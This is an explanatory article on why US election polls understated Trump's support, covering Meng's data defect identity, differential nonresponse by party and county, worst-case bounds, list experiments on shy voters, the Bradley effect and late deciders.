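The derivation of the formula starts with two numbers for each person in the population. *R* is 1 if the person is in the sample and 0 otherwise, and *G* is 1 if the person supports Trump and 0 otherwise. The average of *R* is *f*, the fraction of the population in the sample. Trump's share in the sample is the average of *R* × *G* divided by *f*. Subtracting his true share, the average of *G*, leaves the covariance of *R* and *G* divided by *f*. A covariance is a correlation multiplied by two standard deviations. Dividing the standard deviation of *R*, √(*f*(1 − *f*)), by *f* gives the middle term.

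The "data defect correlation", ρ, measures how strongly being in the sample is correlated with supporting Trump across the whole population. It averages zero under random sampling and is negative if his supporters are less likely to take part. The middle term depends on how much of the population the sample leaves out, and is zero when the sample includes everyone. The last term, σ, is the standard deviation of support in the population, or √(*p*(1 − *p*)). It is largest, at 0.5, when voters are evenly divided.

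In an example based on 2016, Meng supposes that all the polls in the last weeks of the campaign together reached 1% of eligible voters, or about 2.3 million people. If the race is tied and 0.95% of Trump's supporters and 1.05% of other voters take part, then ρ is about −0.005, the middle term is √99, or 9.95, and σ is 0.5. Their product is about −0.025, so the combined polls show Trump at 47.5% when his true share is 50%, an error of 5 points in the margin. The odds formula gives the same answer, since 0.95/1.05 equals 47.5/52.5.

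A correlation of −0.005 would be negligible in most research, but here the middle term multiplies it by almost 10. Pollsters cannot calculate ρ from their own data, because everyone in the sample has *R* = 1, so they can only work it out after the election, when they know the error. Even then, the identity assumes that people answered truthfully, and the estimate of ρ can also reflect a mismatch between the people surveyed and the people who voted.

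To see why a larger sample does not help, write Δ for the proportion of Trump's supporters in the sample minus the proportion of other voters in it. In Meng's example, Δ is −0.001. The correlation can be written as ρ = Δσ/√(*f*(1 − *f*)), and substituting this into the identity gives

error = *p*(1 − *p*) × Δ/*f*

If the pollster contacts twice as many people and they respond at the same rates, Δ and *f* both double and the error stays the same, but the correlation ρ changes. A poll of 1,000 people with the same relative gap in response would still have an error of 2.5 points in Trump's share, with a ρ of only about −0.0001. Comparing ρ between surveys of very different sizes is therefore a poor way to tell which had the more reluctant respondents.

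Effective sample size expresses this error as the size of the perfect random sample that would be equally inaccurate. A random sample of *n* people has a mean squared error of σ²/*n*. Adding a bias of *B* in Trump's share raises this to σ²/*n* + *B*², so the effective size satisfies

1/*n*(effective) = 1/*n* + *B*²/σ²

With a bias of 2.5 points in a tied race, the last term is 1/400, so the effective sample size cannot exceed 400 no matter how many people the pollster interviews.

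| Respondents | Stated margin of error | Effective sample size | Chance that the stated range includes the true share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.4 | 222 | 80% |
| 1,000 | 3.1 | 286 | 65% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 | 385 | 0.1% |
| 2.3 million | 0.06 | 400 | 0% |

*Tied race, with a bias of 2.5 percentage points in one candidate's share.*

The larger samples are slightly more accurate, but their stated ranges narrow around the wrong number. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox, in which "the bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves." The same limit applies to polling averages. An error of 2.7 points in the margin, as in 2024, caps the effective sample size at about 1,370, even for an average of hundreds of polls.

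The loss in ordinary polls is usually smaller than in Meng's example. The typical error in the 1998–2014 state polls was about twice what random sampling would produce, and *Survey Statistics Total Margin of Error II* (2026), a post on Gelman's blog, places these polls between random samples and Meng's worst cases. Doubling the typical error quadruples the mean squared error, so a poll of 800 people was about as accurate as a random sample of 200. The loss can be far larger in unweighted data. Chooi (2026) calculates effective sample sizes of 12 to 22 per state for a large 2024 survey in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*.

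Weighting replaces ρ in the identity with the correlation between support and each person's weight, with a weight of zero for people outside the sample. Pollsters hope that this correlation is closer to zero. But weighting also increases the middle term to √((1 − *f* + *CV*²)/*f*), where *CV* is the standard deviation of the respondents' weights divided by their mean. Very uneven weights can therefore increase the error unless they reduce the correlation enough to compensate.

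### Response that changes during a campaign

If the ratio of response rates changes during a campaign, poll results shift even when nobody changes their mind. The error also changes, so subtracting one month's average from the next does not remove it.

*The Mythical Swing Voter* (Gelman, Goel and colleagues, 2016) examines a large apparent swing in the 2012 presidential campaign. In mid-September, Barack Obama led the Republican, Mitt Romney, by about 4 points. After their first debate on October 3, which observers thought had gone badly for Obama, Romney led in nine of the next twelve polls. The Pew Research Center had Obama ahead 51% to 42% in September and tied with Romney at 46% in October.

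Pew had also asked how people voted in 2008. Between the two polls, the share who recalled voting for Obama fell from 47% to 42%, while the share for John McCain rose from 32% to 37%. The ratio of Obama to McCain voters therefore fell from 1.47 to 1.14. If people reported their 2008 votes consistently and chance played no part, Obama voters' response rate fell by about 23% relative to that of McCain voters. But some people might have changed their account of 2008 along with their current preference, which can't be ruled out because the two polls interviewed different people.

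The researchers therefore used a panel, which interviews the same people repeatedly. They offered a daily survey on the Xbox gaming platform during the last 45 days of the campaign and collected 750,148 interviews from 345,858 people. Their main analysis followed the 83,283 people who answered at least once before the first debate. Each had reported their demographics, party, ideology and 2008 vote when they first joined, so the debate could not have affected those answers.

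When each day's respondents were adjusted for demographics alone, using MRP, Obama's share of the two-party vote fell by six points in the four days after the debate, much the same swing as in the public polls. Adjusting for party, ideology and 2008 vote as well reduced the fall to two to three points. Most of the apparent swing came from Democrats answering less often. Among the 12,425 people who answered in both the week before the debate and the week after it, an estimated 0.5% switched from Obama to Romney, and 0.2% switched the other way.

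The Xbox panel was unrepresentative of the electorate, with 93% men and 66% under 30, so these results depend heavily on the adjustment. A separate panel run by the research organization RAND provides a check. It followed 3,666 people, paid them two dollars an interview, and had a response rate of about 80%, so the mix of respondents could not change much. After the debate, Obama's two-party share never fell below 51% in the RAND panel, while it dropped from 55% to 48% in Pew's polls.

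Gelman and colleagues acknowledge that people who stop answering polls may also be less likely to vote, so polls could be wrong about preferences but still predict the result well. They consider this speculative, because Democrats were answering polls at their earlier rate by the third debate and the partisan makeup of the electorate had changed little over many elections.

Gelman reports in *Don't Believe the Bounce* (2016) that the same thing happened in the summer of 2016, when Trump supporters became more likely to answer polls after the Republican convention, and Democrats after their own. In *Failure and Success in Political Polling and Election Forecasting* (2021), Gelman describes a feedback effect in which good news for a candidate encourages supporters to respond, making a small real gain look large.

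News late in a campaign could therefore skew the final polls towards either party. It less easily explains why polls erred in the same direction in three presidential elections, unless the late news happened to favor the Democrats each time. A lasting gap in response rates would be a simpler explanation.

### How wrong a poll could be in the worst case

The calculations so far assume a particular gap in response rates, but a pollster does not know the gap before the election. Dominitz and Manski give a worst-case range for Trump's share in the Times/Siena poll, from 0.7% to 99.4%, which assumes nothing about the people who did not answer. Such a range is always as wide as the nonresponse rate. Weighting cannot narrow it without further assumptions, because the preferences of non-respondents within each demographic group are also unknown.

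Dominitz and Manski recommend reporting the middle of the range with a "total margin of error", the square root of the largest possible mean squared error. They also show how assumptions about non-respondents would reduce this margin. The last column of the table, calculated with the odds formula, shows the largest ratio of Trump supporters' response rate to Biden supporters' response rate that each assumption allows.

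| Assumed support for Trump among non-respondents | Estimate of Trump's share | Total margin of error | Largest ratio of response rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anything from 0% to 100% | 50.1% | 49.3 | about 160 to 1 |
| Between 30% and 70% | 50.1% | 19.7 | 2.7 to 1 |
| Up to 10 points lower than among respondents | 49.5% | 5.1 | 1.5 to 1 |

The usual objection is that these ranges are too wide to be useful. In 1997, Little and Gelman called bounds that assume nothing about non-respondents "so wide as to be often useless". Gelman adds that most national pre-election polls come within 4 points of the result, which would be remarkable if response rates could differ by close to 160 to 1. Even the narrowest assumption in the table allows Trump supporters to answer 50% more often than Biden supporters, but a difference of about 5% is enough to produce the 2024 error.

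Little and Gelman prefer to limit the ratio between the two sides' response rates, and suggest as an example that neither side responds more than 1.5 times as often as the other. If 70% of people respond and 20% of respondents say yes, this limit puts the true share of yes between 14% and 27%, compared with 14% to 44% without it. The same limit is nearly useless for a close election, because a tied poll would be consistent with a true share anywhere from 40% to 60%. To get the margin within 3 points, a pollster has to assume that the two response rates, after weighting, are within about 6% of each other.

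Past elections offer some support for that assumption, since polls have usually been accurate enough to imply a ratio close to 1. Dominitz and Manski's bounds are too wide to use as a forecast, and their total margin of error would make almost every poll look uninformative. But they are right that a new poll contains no evidence about whether its non-respondents resemble its respondents.

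## Evidence that Trump voters were missing from samples, and why

Researchers who suspect that Trump voters were missing from polls have had to look for evidence outside the polls. They have compared samples with election results, looked up non-respondents in voter registration files, and paid people to answer surveys.

### What the inquiry into 2020 could rule out

The American Association for Public Opinion Research set up a task force on the 2020 polls a year before the election. Its report, *Task Force on 2020 Pre-Election Polling* by Clinton, Agiesta and colleagues, drew on more than 2,800 public polls and found the largest national error in 40 years. Polls leaned towards Democrats whether pollsters dialed random numbers, called people from voter lists or recruited them online. The lean was 5.3 points in states that Trump had won by more than five points in 2016, and 3.5 points in states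 that Hillary Clinton had won by more than five.

The task force ruled out several explanations for the polling error. Of the 317 late state polls in 2020 whose weighting it could identify, 92% weighted by education, a step that many people had blamed state polls for omitting in 2016. Biden supporters who said they would vote generally did. One polling organization checked its respondents against voting records and found, in Arizona for example, that 94% of Biden's supporters and 93% of Trump's had voted. The mix of early and Election Day voters was also right on average in the 23 state polls that reported it. The task force also rejected late decisions and concealed support for Trump as main causes. It rejected concealed support partly because polls of Senate and governors' races had larger errors.

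That left the possibility that the people who answered didn't represent the electorate. To see who might be missing, Clinton and colleagues reweighted each of 19 telephone polls to match the actual 2020 vote in different types of county. This hardly changed the samples' makeup by age, race, sex or education, but it did change their makeup by party. In a national poll, the Republican share of the sample rose from 30.7% to 33.7%, and the Democratic share fell from 35.7% to 33.5%.

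Clinton and colleagues explain why this doesn't prove that the polls had too few Republicans. Imagine a tied race in which 40% of voters are Democrats, 40% are Republicans and 20% are independents who split evenly. The pollster gets the size of each group right, but most of the independents who support Trump refuse to answer, so the ones who respond favor Biden by three to one. The poll shows Biden ahead by 55% to 45%. Reweighting the poll to match the tied result gives Trump supporters more weight and Biden supporters less, so Republicans rise to 44% of the sample and Democrats fall to 36%, while independents fall only to 19%. The poll then seems to have had too few Republicans and too many Democrats, although the whole error came from the independents.

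The same reweighting also changed how the samples had voted in 2016, according to what respondents told the pollsters.

| State | Trump's actual lead in 2016 | Lead recalled in the weighted 2020 poll | Lead recalled after reweighting to the 2020 result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida | 1 | 4 | 10 |
| Iowa | 10 | 11 | 22 |
| Michigan | 0.3 | 2 | 6 |
| Pennsylvania | 1 | 4 | 8 |
| Wisconsin | 1 | 3 | 12 |

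*Trump's lead over Hillary Clinton, in percentage points. Polls by telephone from voter lists, compiled by Clinton and colleagues.*

The Wisconsin sample had about the right balance of 2016 voters. To reproduce the 2020 result, it would have needed respondents who had backed Trump by 12 points in 2016. Perhaps the 2016 Trump voters who answered polls in 2020 were more open to Biden than those who did not. Or perhaps more of Trump's 2016 voters than Hillary Clinton's voted again in 2020, in which case the 2016 result was the wrong target. The gap could also come from people who had not voted in 2016. Clinton and colleagues concluded, largely by elimination, that nonresponse caused at least some of the error, but they could not determine which voters were missing.

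### Response by party

Voter files offer a more direct test because they list the people who refuse as well as the people who answer. *Reluctant Republicans?* (Clinton, Lapinski and Trussler, 2022) uses telephone polls from 12 states, conducted before the 2020 election as part of the National Exit Poll. Interviewers called people on registration lists and recorded the outcome of each call, so the paper could compare those who took the survey with those who hung up. Democrats were 3 percentage points more likely to cooperate than Republicans, and 6 points more likely than independents. These gaps remained after controlling for age, gender, race, urban or rural location, local support for Trump and the effects of COVID-19.

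A three-point gap in response rates causes a larger polling error when response rates are low, because the error depends on the ratio between the rates. If 30% of Democrats and 27% of Republicans who picked up the phone agreed to take part, a population with equal numbers of each would show a false Democratic lead of about 5 points.

When the researchers adjusted the polls as if Republicans and Democrats had cooperated at equal rates, the average error in the margin fell by 4 points. This is good evidence that unequal cooperation contributed to the 2020 miss, but large errors remained in some swing states. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, a think tank, Clinton named Wisconsin and Pennsylvania as examples and pointed to poor data on party, which companies often have to infer from the primaries people voted in or the neighborhoods they live in. That explanation fits Wisconsin, where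 voters do not register by party, better than Pennsylvania, where they do. The other possible explanation is that the Republicans who took the survey were less loyal to Trump than those who hung up. Clinton also said the study could not determine whether Republicans had been reluctant to take part or Democrats unusually eager.

A gap in raw response rates does not always become an error in the published poll, because pollsters who know each person's party can correct the balance between parties. Nate Cohn of the New York Times reported that registered Democrats were 28% more likely than registered Republicans to respond to the paper's Senate polls in 2022. Without weighting, a gap that size would turn a tied race into a Democratic lead of about 12 points. Yet public polls that year had almost no overall lean toward either party.

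In a 2018 Pew Research Center telephone poll, by contrast, Republicans were more likely than Democrats to respond. The sample as drawn matched the national voter file, with 55% likely Democrats and 33% likely Republicans, so the imbalance must have arisen after the draw.

Shortly before the 2026 midterms, a Washington Post poll of Kansas showed the Republican senator, Roger Marshall, far behind Adam Hamilton. The Post doubted the result but published it, explaining that Democrats had talked readily to its interviewers and Republicans had been much less willing. Talking Points Memo's *Poll-mageddon* praised the decision to publish, because pollsters often bury a surprising late result or adjust it towards the consensus. Polls understated Democrats in most Senate races that November, so a visible shortage of Republican respondents was a poor guide to the direction of the final error.

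### Differences among Republicans

A sample can have the right number of Republicans but still not represent Republicans as a whole, which is a harder problem for pollsters. Ekins, who directs polling at the Cato Institute, suspects that particular types of Republicans avoid surveys. One way to look for them is geographically, because official results show how each county voted.

Clinton and colleagues reweighted a national 2020 poll in which 23% of the sample came from the most pro-Trump counties, which had cast a fifth of the national vote. The poll slightly overrepresented these counties, yet its vote estimates were furthest off there, so too few of the people sampled within them were Trump supporters.

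Pasek and colleagues found a similar pattern in 2024, using individual responses that pollsters had shared. They divided counties into ten groups by their 2020 vote and compared respondents' preferences in each group with the actual vote in those respondents' counties. Polls overstated Democratic support in the most Republican counties, which means Republicans there were less likely than their Democratic neighbors to end up in the sample. A pollster could match the population of every region and still have this problem. Pasek and colleagues consider it the most consequential gap they found among groups of voters.

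Polls also slightly overstated Republican support in the most Democratic counties, which a reluctance found only among Trump voters would not explain. It seems more likely that survey respondents are less typical of their neighbors wherever one party dominates, and that the error is larger in Republican areas.

WisPolitics' *Marquette Law pollster Franklin considers tweaks to methodology for 2022 cycle* reports that Charles Franklin, who runs the Marquette poll, had noticed that Republicans in Wisconsin's suburbs supported Trump less strongly than Republicans elsewhere in the state. A sample with the usual number of Republicans could therefore understate Trump's support if too many of them lived in the suburbs. Franklin considered recruiting more people from underrepresented regions or weighting by region, but neither would help if the Trump supporters in a region still refused to take part.

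Polls also understated Hispanic voters' shift towards Trump in 2024, though they got its direction right. Some surveys had Harris winning Hispanic voters by 25 points and others had her behind. This evidence is weaker than the county evidence because no official count records how Hispanic people voted, so Pasek and colleagues had to compare the polls with post-election surveys and voter-file studies. The error probably had a modest effect on the national margin. If Hispanic voters are about a tenth of the electorate, overstating Harris's lead among them by 10 points adds 1 point to her overall margin.

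A few researchers have tried to estimate the missing opinions without waiting for an election. *Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* describes a method that relies on something that affects whether people respond but not what they think, such as random variation in how the pollster approaches them. If people who need more encouragement hold different views from those who respond readily, the difference gives a clue about those who never respond. In a 2019 national survey, ordinary weighting put support for Trump in the Midwest 10 points lower than this method did, but there was no vote that year to check the estimate against.

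### A survey of 60,000 people before final weighting

Chooi looked for missing Trump voters in the 2024 Cooperative Election Study, which interviewed 60,000 adults before and after the election. The study recruits through the polling company YouGov. It draws a target sample of adults from census data, then finds the member of YouGov's panel who most resembles each one in characteristics such as gender and race. Chooi compared each candidate's share in this matched sample with the election result in every state, then used Meng's identity to convert the errors into data defect correlations.

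In 2024, the average correlation for Trump among validated voters (people whose turnout appears in official records) was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016, so his voters were still underrepresented, but somewhat less. For Harris the correlation was +0.0013, so the sample had slightly too many of her voters. Among all respondents, including people who did not vote, it was −0.0044 for Trump and about zero for Harris.

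Only about 3 people took part for every 10,000 votes cast, and at that sampling rate a correlation of −0.0044 lowers Trump's share by about 13 points. The effective sample sizes are therefore very small. The survey had 4,222 respondents in Texas and 88 in Wyoming, but it estimated Trump's vote there no more accurately than random samples of 19 and 17 people would have. The effective sample size was between 12 and 22 in almost every state, and the highest was 27, in West Virginia. Chooi calculates that an effective sample of 1,000 in Pennsylvania would require about 130,000 respondents, more than twice as many as the survey had in the whole country.

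These figures come from the sample before its final weighting, so they do not measure the error of published polls. Chooi used that version because the study's final weights incorporate the 2024 result and would have hidden the problem. Published polls, which pollsters had weighted before the election, did far better that year, overstating the Democratic margin by 2.7 points on average. The 13-point error is in Trump's share alone, and part of it did not come from nonresponse. About 13% of respondents were unsure, did not plan to vote or preferred another candidate, and including them in the total lowers Trump's percentage. To test the effect of the unsure respondents, Chooi assigned all 2,999 of them to Trump, and Trump's share was still too low across the states.

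The study also tests a correction that a pollster could have made before the election. Chooi took the average correlation for Trump in 2016, estimated each state's 2024 turnout from its 2016 rate, and used Meng's identity to calculate how far the new survey would understate his share. Adding that amount back reduced the typical error from 13 points to 5, while weights calculated after the election reduced it only to 9. Metrick and Wang also use past results to correct for nonresponse, and all such methods depend on the old bias returning. The bias did return between 2016 and 2024, but Chooi warns that the correlation could change in future elections.

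### Paying people to respond

In 2022, the New York Times tested whether people who ignore telephone polls would give different answers from those who take part. With the polling company Ipsos, it mailed a questionnaire to 6,100 addresses in Wisconsin, enclosing $5 and promising another $20 for a completed survey. *Give it Time?* (Hendrich and Thomas, 2023) describes up to four mailings to each address over about eight weeks. The survey received 1,610 replies, a response rate of 26%.

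The Times ran a telephone poll at the same time as the mail survey. Hot Air's *The NY Times tried something new to identify possible polling bias* (2022) puts the usual response rate for the paper's telephone polls at 1% and reports that Republicans did slightly better in the mail survey's early results. Outside the Beltway's *Is Political Polling Still Useful?* quotes the Times's later conclusion that the two surveys had similar findings, so the mail survey's response rate, about 26 times as high, made very little difference to the results.

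The mail survey was also accurate. Its weighted estimate of the share of adults who voted Republican was too high by 0.1 points for senator and 0.7 for governor, according to *Early Birds vs. the Full Flock* (Hendrich and Thomas, 2026). Their 2023 analysis of the same survey found overestimates of 1.0 and 1.7 points, so the exact figures depend on the weighting.

This is reassuring about telephone polls in 2022, but that was a midterm year when polls had little overall lean to detect. The experiment would have been far more informative in 2020, when Wisconsin polls missed badly. Even with the payment, no one replied from nearly three-quarters of the addresses. People with no education beyond high school were 26% of those who replied but 38% of the state's adults, so the payment did not bring in everyone whom polls usually miss.

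Hendrich and Thomas also surveyed 946 members of an online panel in Wisconsin. Estimates from the first half to respond, who answered within about two days, understated the Republican vote by 4.2 points for senator and 5.0 for governor. Estimates from the full sample were within half a point for both offices. This suggests that Republicans were slower to reply, which would be a problem for polls that finish in a couple of days. But the early sample needed such uneven weights that it carried about as much information as a sample of 84 people, and chance alone could easily produce a 5-point error in a sample that small.

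### Why Trump supporters might avoid polls

A good explanation of the missing voters should also account for the years when polls did not understate Republican support. The understatement nearly disappeared in 2018 and 2022, and in 2026 polls overstated Republican support.

At most, the pandemic helps to explain why the 2020 polling error was one and a half to two points larger than the errors in 2016 and 2024. It played no part in 2016, and polls still understated Trump's support in 2024. In 2020, Democrats may have been easier to reach because they were more likely to stay at home. Clinton and colleagues found larger errors in states with more COVID-19 cases, and a one-standard-deviation increase in cases per person was associated with an extra 1.1 points of signed error. They caution that a convincing test would have to follow the same states over time.

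Trump's attacks on polls are a more general explanation. He called polls fake and accused pollsters of trying to suppress votes. Clinton and colleagues suggest that this may have made answering a survey a political act, one his strongest supporters refused. But a president's strong supporters tend to vote in midterms too, and Trump was in office for those of 2018 and 2026. If his supporters were boycotting polls, the lean should have appeared in both years. The lean would fade without Trump on the ballot only if they objected mainly to polls about his own elections.

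There is little sign that Trump supporters quit surveys they had already joined. Pew Research Center (2021) found that 22% of Trump's 2016 voters left its panel over the next four years, compared with 19% of other voters, and demographic differences largely explained the gap. This is a weak test of a boycott, since the people most hostile to polls would never have joined. Pew had to adjust its panel more in 2020 than in 2014 to get the partisan balance right, but it had also changed how it recruited people.

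Low social trust should have a longer-lasting effect. People who distrust strangers and institutions may refuse surveys of every kind, and if Trump drew them into the Republican Party, polls will miss them even when the questions have nothing to do with him. Clinton and colleagues cite falling trust in institutions, especially among Republicans, as a reason to take nonresponse seriously. But trust changes slowly, so if this explanation is right, polls should lean Democratic in midterms as well, unless distrustful Republicans vote only when Trump is running. The Wisconsin mail survey offers a small piece of evidence against the trust explanation. After weighting, 77% of respondents said they had received a COVID-19 vaccine, compared with 84% of adults in the state. If the survey had mainly missed distrustful people, we might expect its vaccination rate to be higher than the state's.

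Low interest in politics is the explanation that fits the record best. In the Niskanen Center interview, the political scientist Amnon Cavari said that response rates had fallen because more people refuse, not because pollsters cannot reach them, and that the people who refuse are less educated and less interested in politics. Many such people also skip midterms. Their absence from a sample doesn't skew a poll in a year when they don't vote, but it skews a presidential poll if they turn out and favor one party. Low interest also fits the 2024 New Hampshire primary, where polls overstated Trump's support. A boycott of polls by his supporters should have led the polls to understate it.

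Uninterested people avoided surveys long before 2016, so lack of interest alone does not explain why the lean began that year. Their voting habits must have changed too. Lack of interest also does not directly explain the 2026 error, but a pollster who had given Republicans extra weight to make up for these missing voters would have overstated the party's support in a midterm, when many of those voters stayed home.

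Of the four explanations, only low interest naturally predicts a lean that disappears in midterms and then returns. Clinton and colleagues suggest that Trump's departure may reduce the error if no other candidate mobilizes the same voters.

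## Voters who hide their choice or decide late

Even a perfectly representative sample can still give a wrong result if people's answers don't match their votes. Some may hide their choice from the interviewer. Others may answer honestly but choose or switch candidates after the interview.

### The shy Trump voter

According to the "shy Trump voter" hypothesis, some of Trump's supporters were embarrassed to admit supporting him, so they told pollsters that they were undecided or preferred someone else. If 1% of voters secretly support Trump, the poll's margin is off by 1 point when they claim to be undecided and by 2 points when they name his opponent.

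If some Trump supporters hide their choice out of embarrassment, his support should be higher in online and automated polls than in polls with live interviewers, because embarrassment should be stronger in front of another person. Measured support should also be higher when people can express it without revealing it to anyone.

Coppock (2017), in *Did Shy Trump Supporters Bias the 2016 Polls?*, tested the second prediction with a list experiment, which estimates how many people hold an opinion without identifying them. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 5,290 American adults online in September 2016 and split them at random into two equal groups. The control group saw three things they might vote for: a $15 minimum wage, repeal of the Obamacare health law, and a ban on assault weapons. They reported how many they would vote for, but not which ones. The other group saw the same list plus a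 fourth item, Trump.

Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should have agreed with the same number of the first three items on average. The difference between their average counts therefore estimates the share of people who would vote for Trump. The averages were about 1.55 and 1.84, and the unrounded difference put his support at 29.6%. Earlier in the survey, 32.5% of the same people had chosen Trump when asked an ordinary question, so the indirect method found slightly less support for him.

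The method protects respondents' privacy only if few of them agree with everything or nothing on the list, since those answers reveal their view of every item. Coppock therefore chose policies that rarely appeal to the same person. Only 13% of the control group would have voted for all three, and 11% for none.

This privacy makes the estimate much less precise, because differences in people's views on the other three items add noise. The list experiment's standard error was 3.4 points, compared with 0.8 for the direct question, so its 5,290 respondents provided about as much information as 300 people asked directly. *Errata on Coppock (2017)* puts the list estimate 3.0 points below the direct one, with a standard error of 3.3, so the 95% range for hidden support runs from −9.5 to +3.5 points. To produce the 3.3-point average error in 2016 state polls, between 1.7% and 3.3% of voters would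 have had to hide their support for Trump. The experiment therefore makes a large hidden vote unlikely but cannot rule out one big enough to explain that error.

Coppock also separately analyzed people who had not named Trump when asked directly. The list experiment put his support among them at 3.3%, which would add 2.2 points to his overall share, with a standard error of 2.9. But this analysis failed a check because the list experiment showed only 85.7% support among people who had openly chosen Trump. It should have shown 100%, and the gap is too large to attribute to chance. Some people may have miscounted, or said they supported Trump when they did not. If the list experiment missed some of his open supporters, it could have missed hidden ones too.

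Of 25 groups checked for signs of hiding support for Trump, only Hispanic respondents showed a statistically significant difference between the list experiment and the direct question after adjustment for demographics and party. Their support for Trump was lower in the list experiment, the opposite of what hidden support would produce. Chance alone would produce about one significant result in 25.

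### Telephone and online polls

Coppock's respondents answered online, with no interviewer to embarrass them, so the result may not apply to telephone polls. During the 2016 Republican primary campaign, a study by the pollster Kyle Dropp found about 6 points more support for Trump online than in live telephone interviews. A second study, during the general election campaign, found a much smaller difference, although Coppock notes that some of it remained among wealthier and college-educated voters. These voters might have had more reason to feel embarrassed if their friends and colleagues disapproved of Trump.

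Telephone and online polls reach different people, so a gap between their results does not prove that anyone lied. USC ran an online poll that often showed more support for Trump than telephone polls did. The university's Schaeffer Center says that "hidden" Trump voters might have been unwilling to admit their choice or might have avoided polls altogether.

The final polls of 2016 do not show the pattern that should appear if voters were embarrassed to tell an interviewer their choice. *An Evaluation of 2016 Election Polls in the United States* (Kennedy, Blumenthal and colleagues, 2017), the American Association for Public Opinion Research's inquiry into that election, found that internet polls were about as accurate as live telephone polls after allowing for where and when each poll took place. Automated telephone polls, which use a recorded voice, had about 1 point less absolute error.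 But Republican-affiliated firms conducted more of the automated polls, and their assumptions about turnout may have been more favorable to Trump.

In 2020, live telephone polls that dialed random numbers had the largest lean towards Democrats, at 6.0 points, according to Clinton and colleagues. Polls that combined online responses with live telephone interviews had the smallest, at 2.4 points, so the presence of an interviewer does not explain the difference well. Each group had only about 30 polls, and one firm conducted nearly half of the polls that combined both methods.

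Online polls grew from 38% of national polls in 2016 to 64% in 2020. If people were mainly hiding their support from live interviewers, this shift should have reduced the error, but the national error rose from +1.0 to +3.7.

### The Bradley effect

Researchers had investigated a similar idea long before Trump ran for office. The "Bradley effect", or "Wilder effect", is the theory that some white voters falsely claimed to support a Black candidate, or to be undecided, because they did not want to seem racist. In 1982 Tom Bradley, the Black mayor of Los Angeles, led in polls for governor of California but lost to a white Republican by just over 1 point. Taranto's *Is the "Wilder effect" the result of pro-black bias?* reports that seven years later Douglas Wilder, who is also Black, led by between 4 and 15 points in polls for governor of Virginia and won by less than 0.4.

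In a 2009 paper, the political scientist Daniel Hopkins tested the theory on 133 elections for governor and senator between 1989 and 2006. Wang (2008), in *The disappearing Bradley effect*, quotes the main result from an early version. Before 1996, polls overstated Black candidates' share of the vote by a median of 3.1 points. From 1996 onwards, the median was an understatement of 0.3 points. If the white opponents gained what the Black candidates lost, the earlier figure means the margin was off by about 6 points, more than any average error of the Trump years. The pre-1996 figure rests on few cases, because parties seldom nominated Black candidates for these offices.

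Some of that gap may have had nothing to do with race. Hopkins found that polls overstated front-runners' support by an average of 1.9 points, and both Bradley and Wilder were ahead. The pollster Andrew Kohut suggested another possibility, that white voters with negative views of Black people were less likely to take part in polls. If so, nonresponse would explain the error that is most often cited as evidence of voters lying to pollsters.

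By 2008, when Barack Obama ran for president, the effect was hard to find. Good Authority's *Whither the Wilder Effect* (2008) reports Hopkins's finding that Obama did slightly better in that year's primaries than in the polls. Polls of the general election had almost no lean. Pacific Standard's *Are Polls Overstating Obama’s Support?* mentions a second study of Black candidates with a different conclusion.

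The Bradley effect shows that a polling error linked to a type of candidate can last for several elections and then vanish. It also suggests that when voters hide their choice in one race, the error may be limited to that race. In Virginia in 1989, exit polls wrongly showed Wilder winning by ten points but were accurate for the other statewide races. The polling errors of the Trump years extended to Senate and governors' races, which shyness about supporting Trump should not have affected.

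### Late deciders in 2016

An unusually large number of voters had not committed to either major candidate in 2016. The forecasting site Votamatic estimated that they made up as much as 12% of voters going into Election Day, including supporters of minor candidates. Kennedy and colleagues estimated the effect of late decisions from exit polls, which ask people how they voted and when they decided. In Wisconsin, 14% of voters decided in the final week, and Trump won them by 29 points. He lost by 2 points among those who had decided earlier. Late deciders therefore moved the state's margin toward Trump by 0.14 × (29 + 2), or 4.3 points.

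| Place | Decided in final week | Trump's lead among late deciders | Trump's lead among earlier deciders | Trump's gain from late deciders | Error in final forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wisconsin | 14% | 29 | −2 | 4.3 | 6.0 |
| Pennsylvania | 15% | 17 | 2 | 2.3 | 4.4 |
| Michigan | 13% | 11 | 0 | 1.4 | 4.5 |
| Florida | 11% | 17 | −1 | 2.0 | – |
| National | 13% | 3 | −3 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

*Leads, gains and errors are in percentage points of margin. Exit-poll figures are from Kennedy and colleagues. Errors are for FiveThirtyEight's final forecasts, as given by Coppock.*

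Late decisions could account for most of the error in Wisconsin, about half in Pennsylvania and less than a third in Michigan. These are rough estimates, because people may misremember when they decided, and some late deciders had probably already told a pollster which way they were leaning.

It isn't clear why late deciders favored Trump. Hillary Clinton's campaign blamed the FBI director's October 28 announcement that the bureau would review new evidence about her emails. But Kennedy and colleagues found that her lead in national tracking polls had begun to shrink several days earlier. The announcement may have lowered her support by about 2 points at first, but it was recovering by Election Day.

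Interviewing the same people before and after an election measures changed answers more directly. The Pew Research Center called back people from its August and October polls and reached 1,254 who said they had voted. About 11% reported a vote that differed from their earlier answer, a normal share. In previous elections such changes had roughly cancelled out, but this time the people who changed voted for Trump by a margin of 16 points. Changed answers reduced Clinton's lead across the whole sample by 2.3 points, from 6.5 in the first interviews to 4.2 in the second.

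Only 0.4% of the sample moved from Clinton to Trump, while 4.0% moved to Trump from a minor candidate or from giving no preference. The callbacks cannot distinguish shy voters from late deciders, because someone who says "undecided" in October and "Trump" in November could be either. A few people may also have falsely said they voted for the winner.

Enns, Lagodny and Schuldt (2017), in *Understanding the 2016 US Presidential Polls*, argue that hidden Trump supporters were important and that nonresponse and late decisions cannot fully explain the 2016 errors. Good Authority's *Why the polls missed in 2016* describes two surveys they helped to run that October, one online (1,541 people) and one by telephone (625), in which more than 20% of respondents named neither Clinton nor Trump. Many of these respondents could have been hiding their support for a candidate, but they could also have been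 undecided. Kennedy and colleagues ran several other tests for shy Trump voters and found no evidence of them.

### Why late decisions do not explain 2020

By 2020, too few voters were uncommitted for their votes to explain the polling error. In state polls from the last three days of the campaign, only 3.5% of respondents named someone other than Trump or Joe Biden or gave no preference. Even if all of them had voted for Trump, they would not have accounted for all of the 3.9-point error in those polls.

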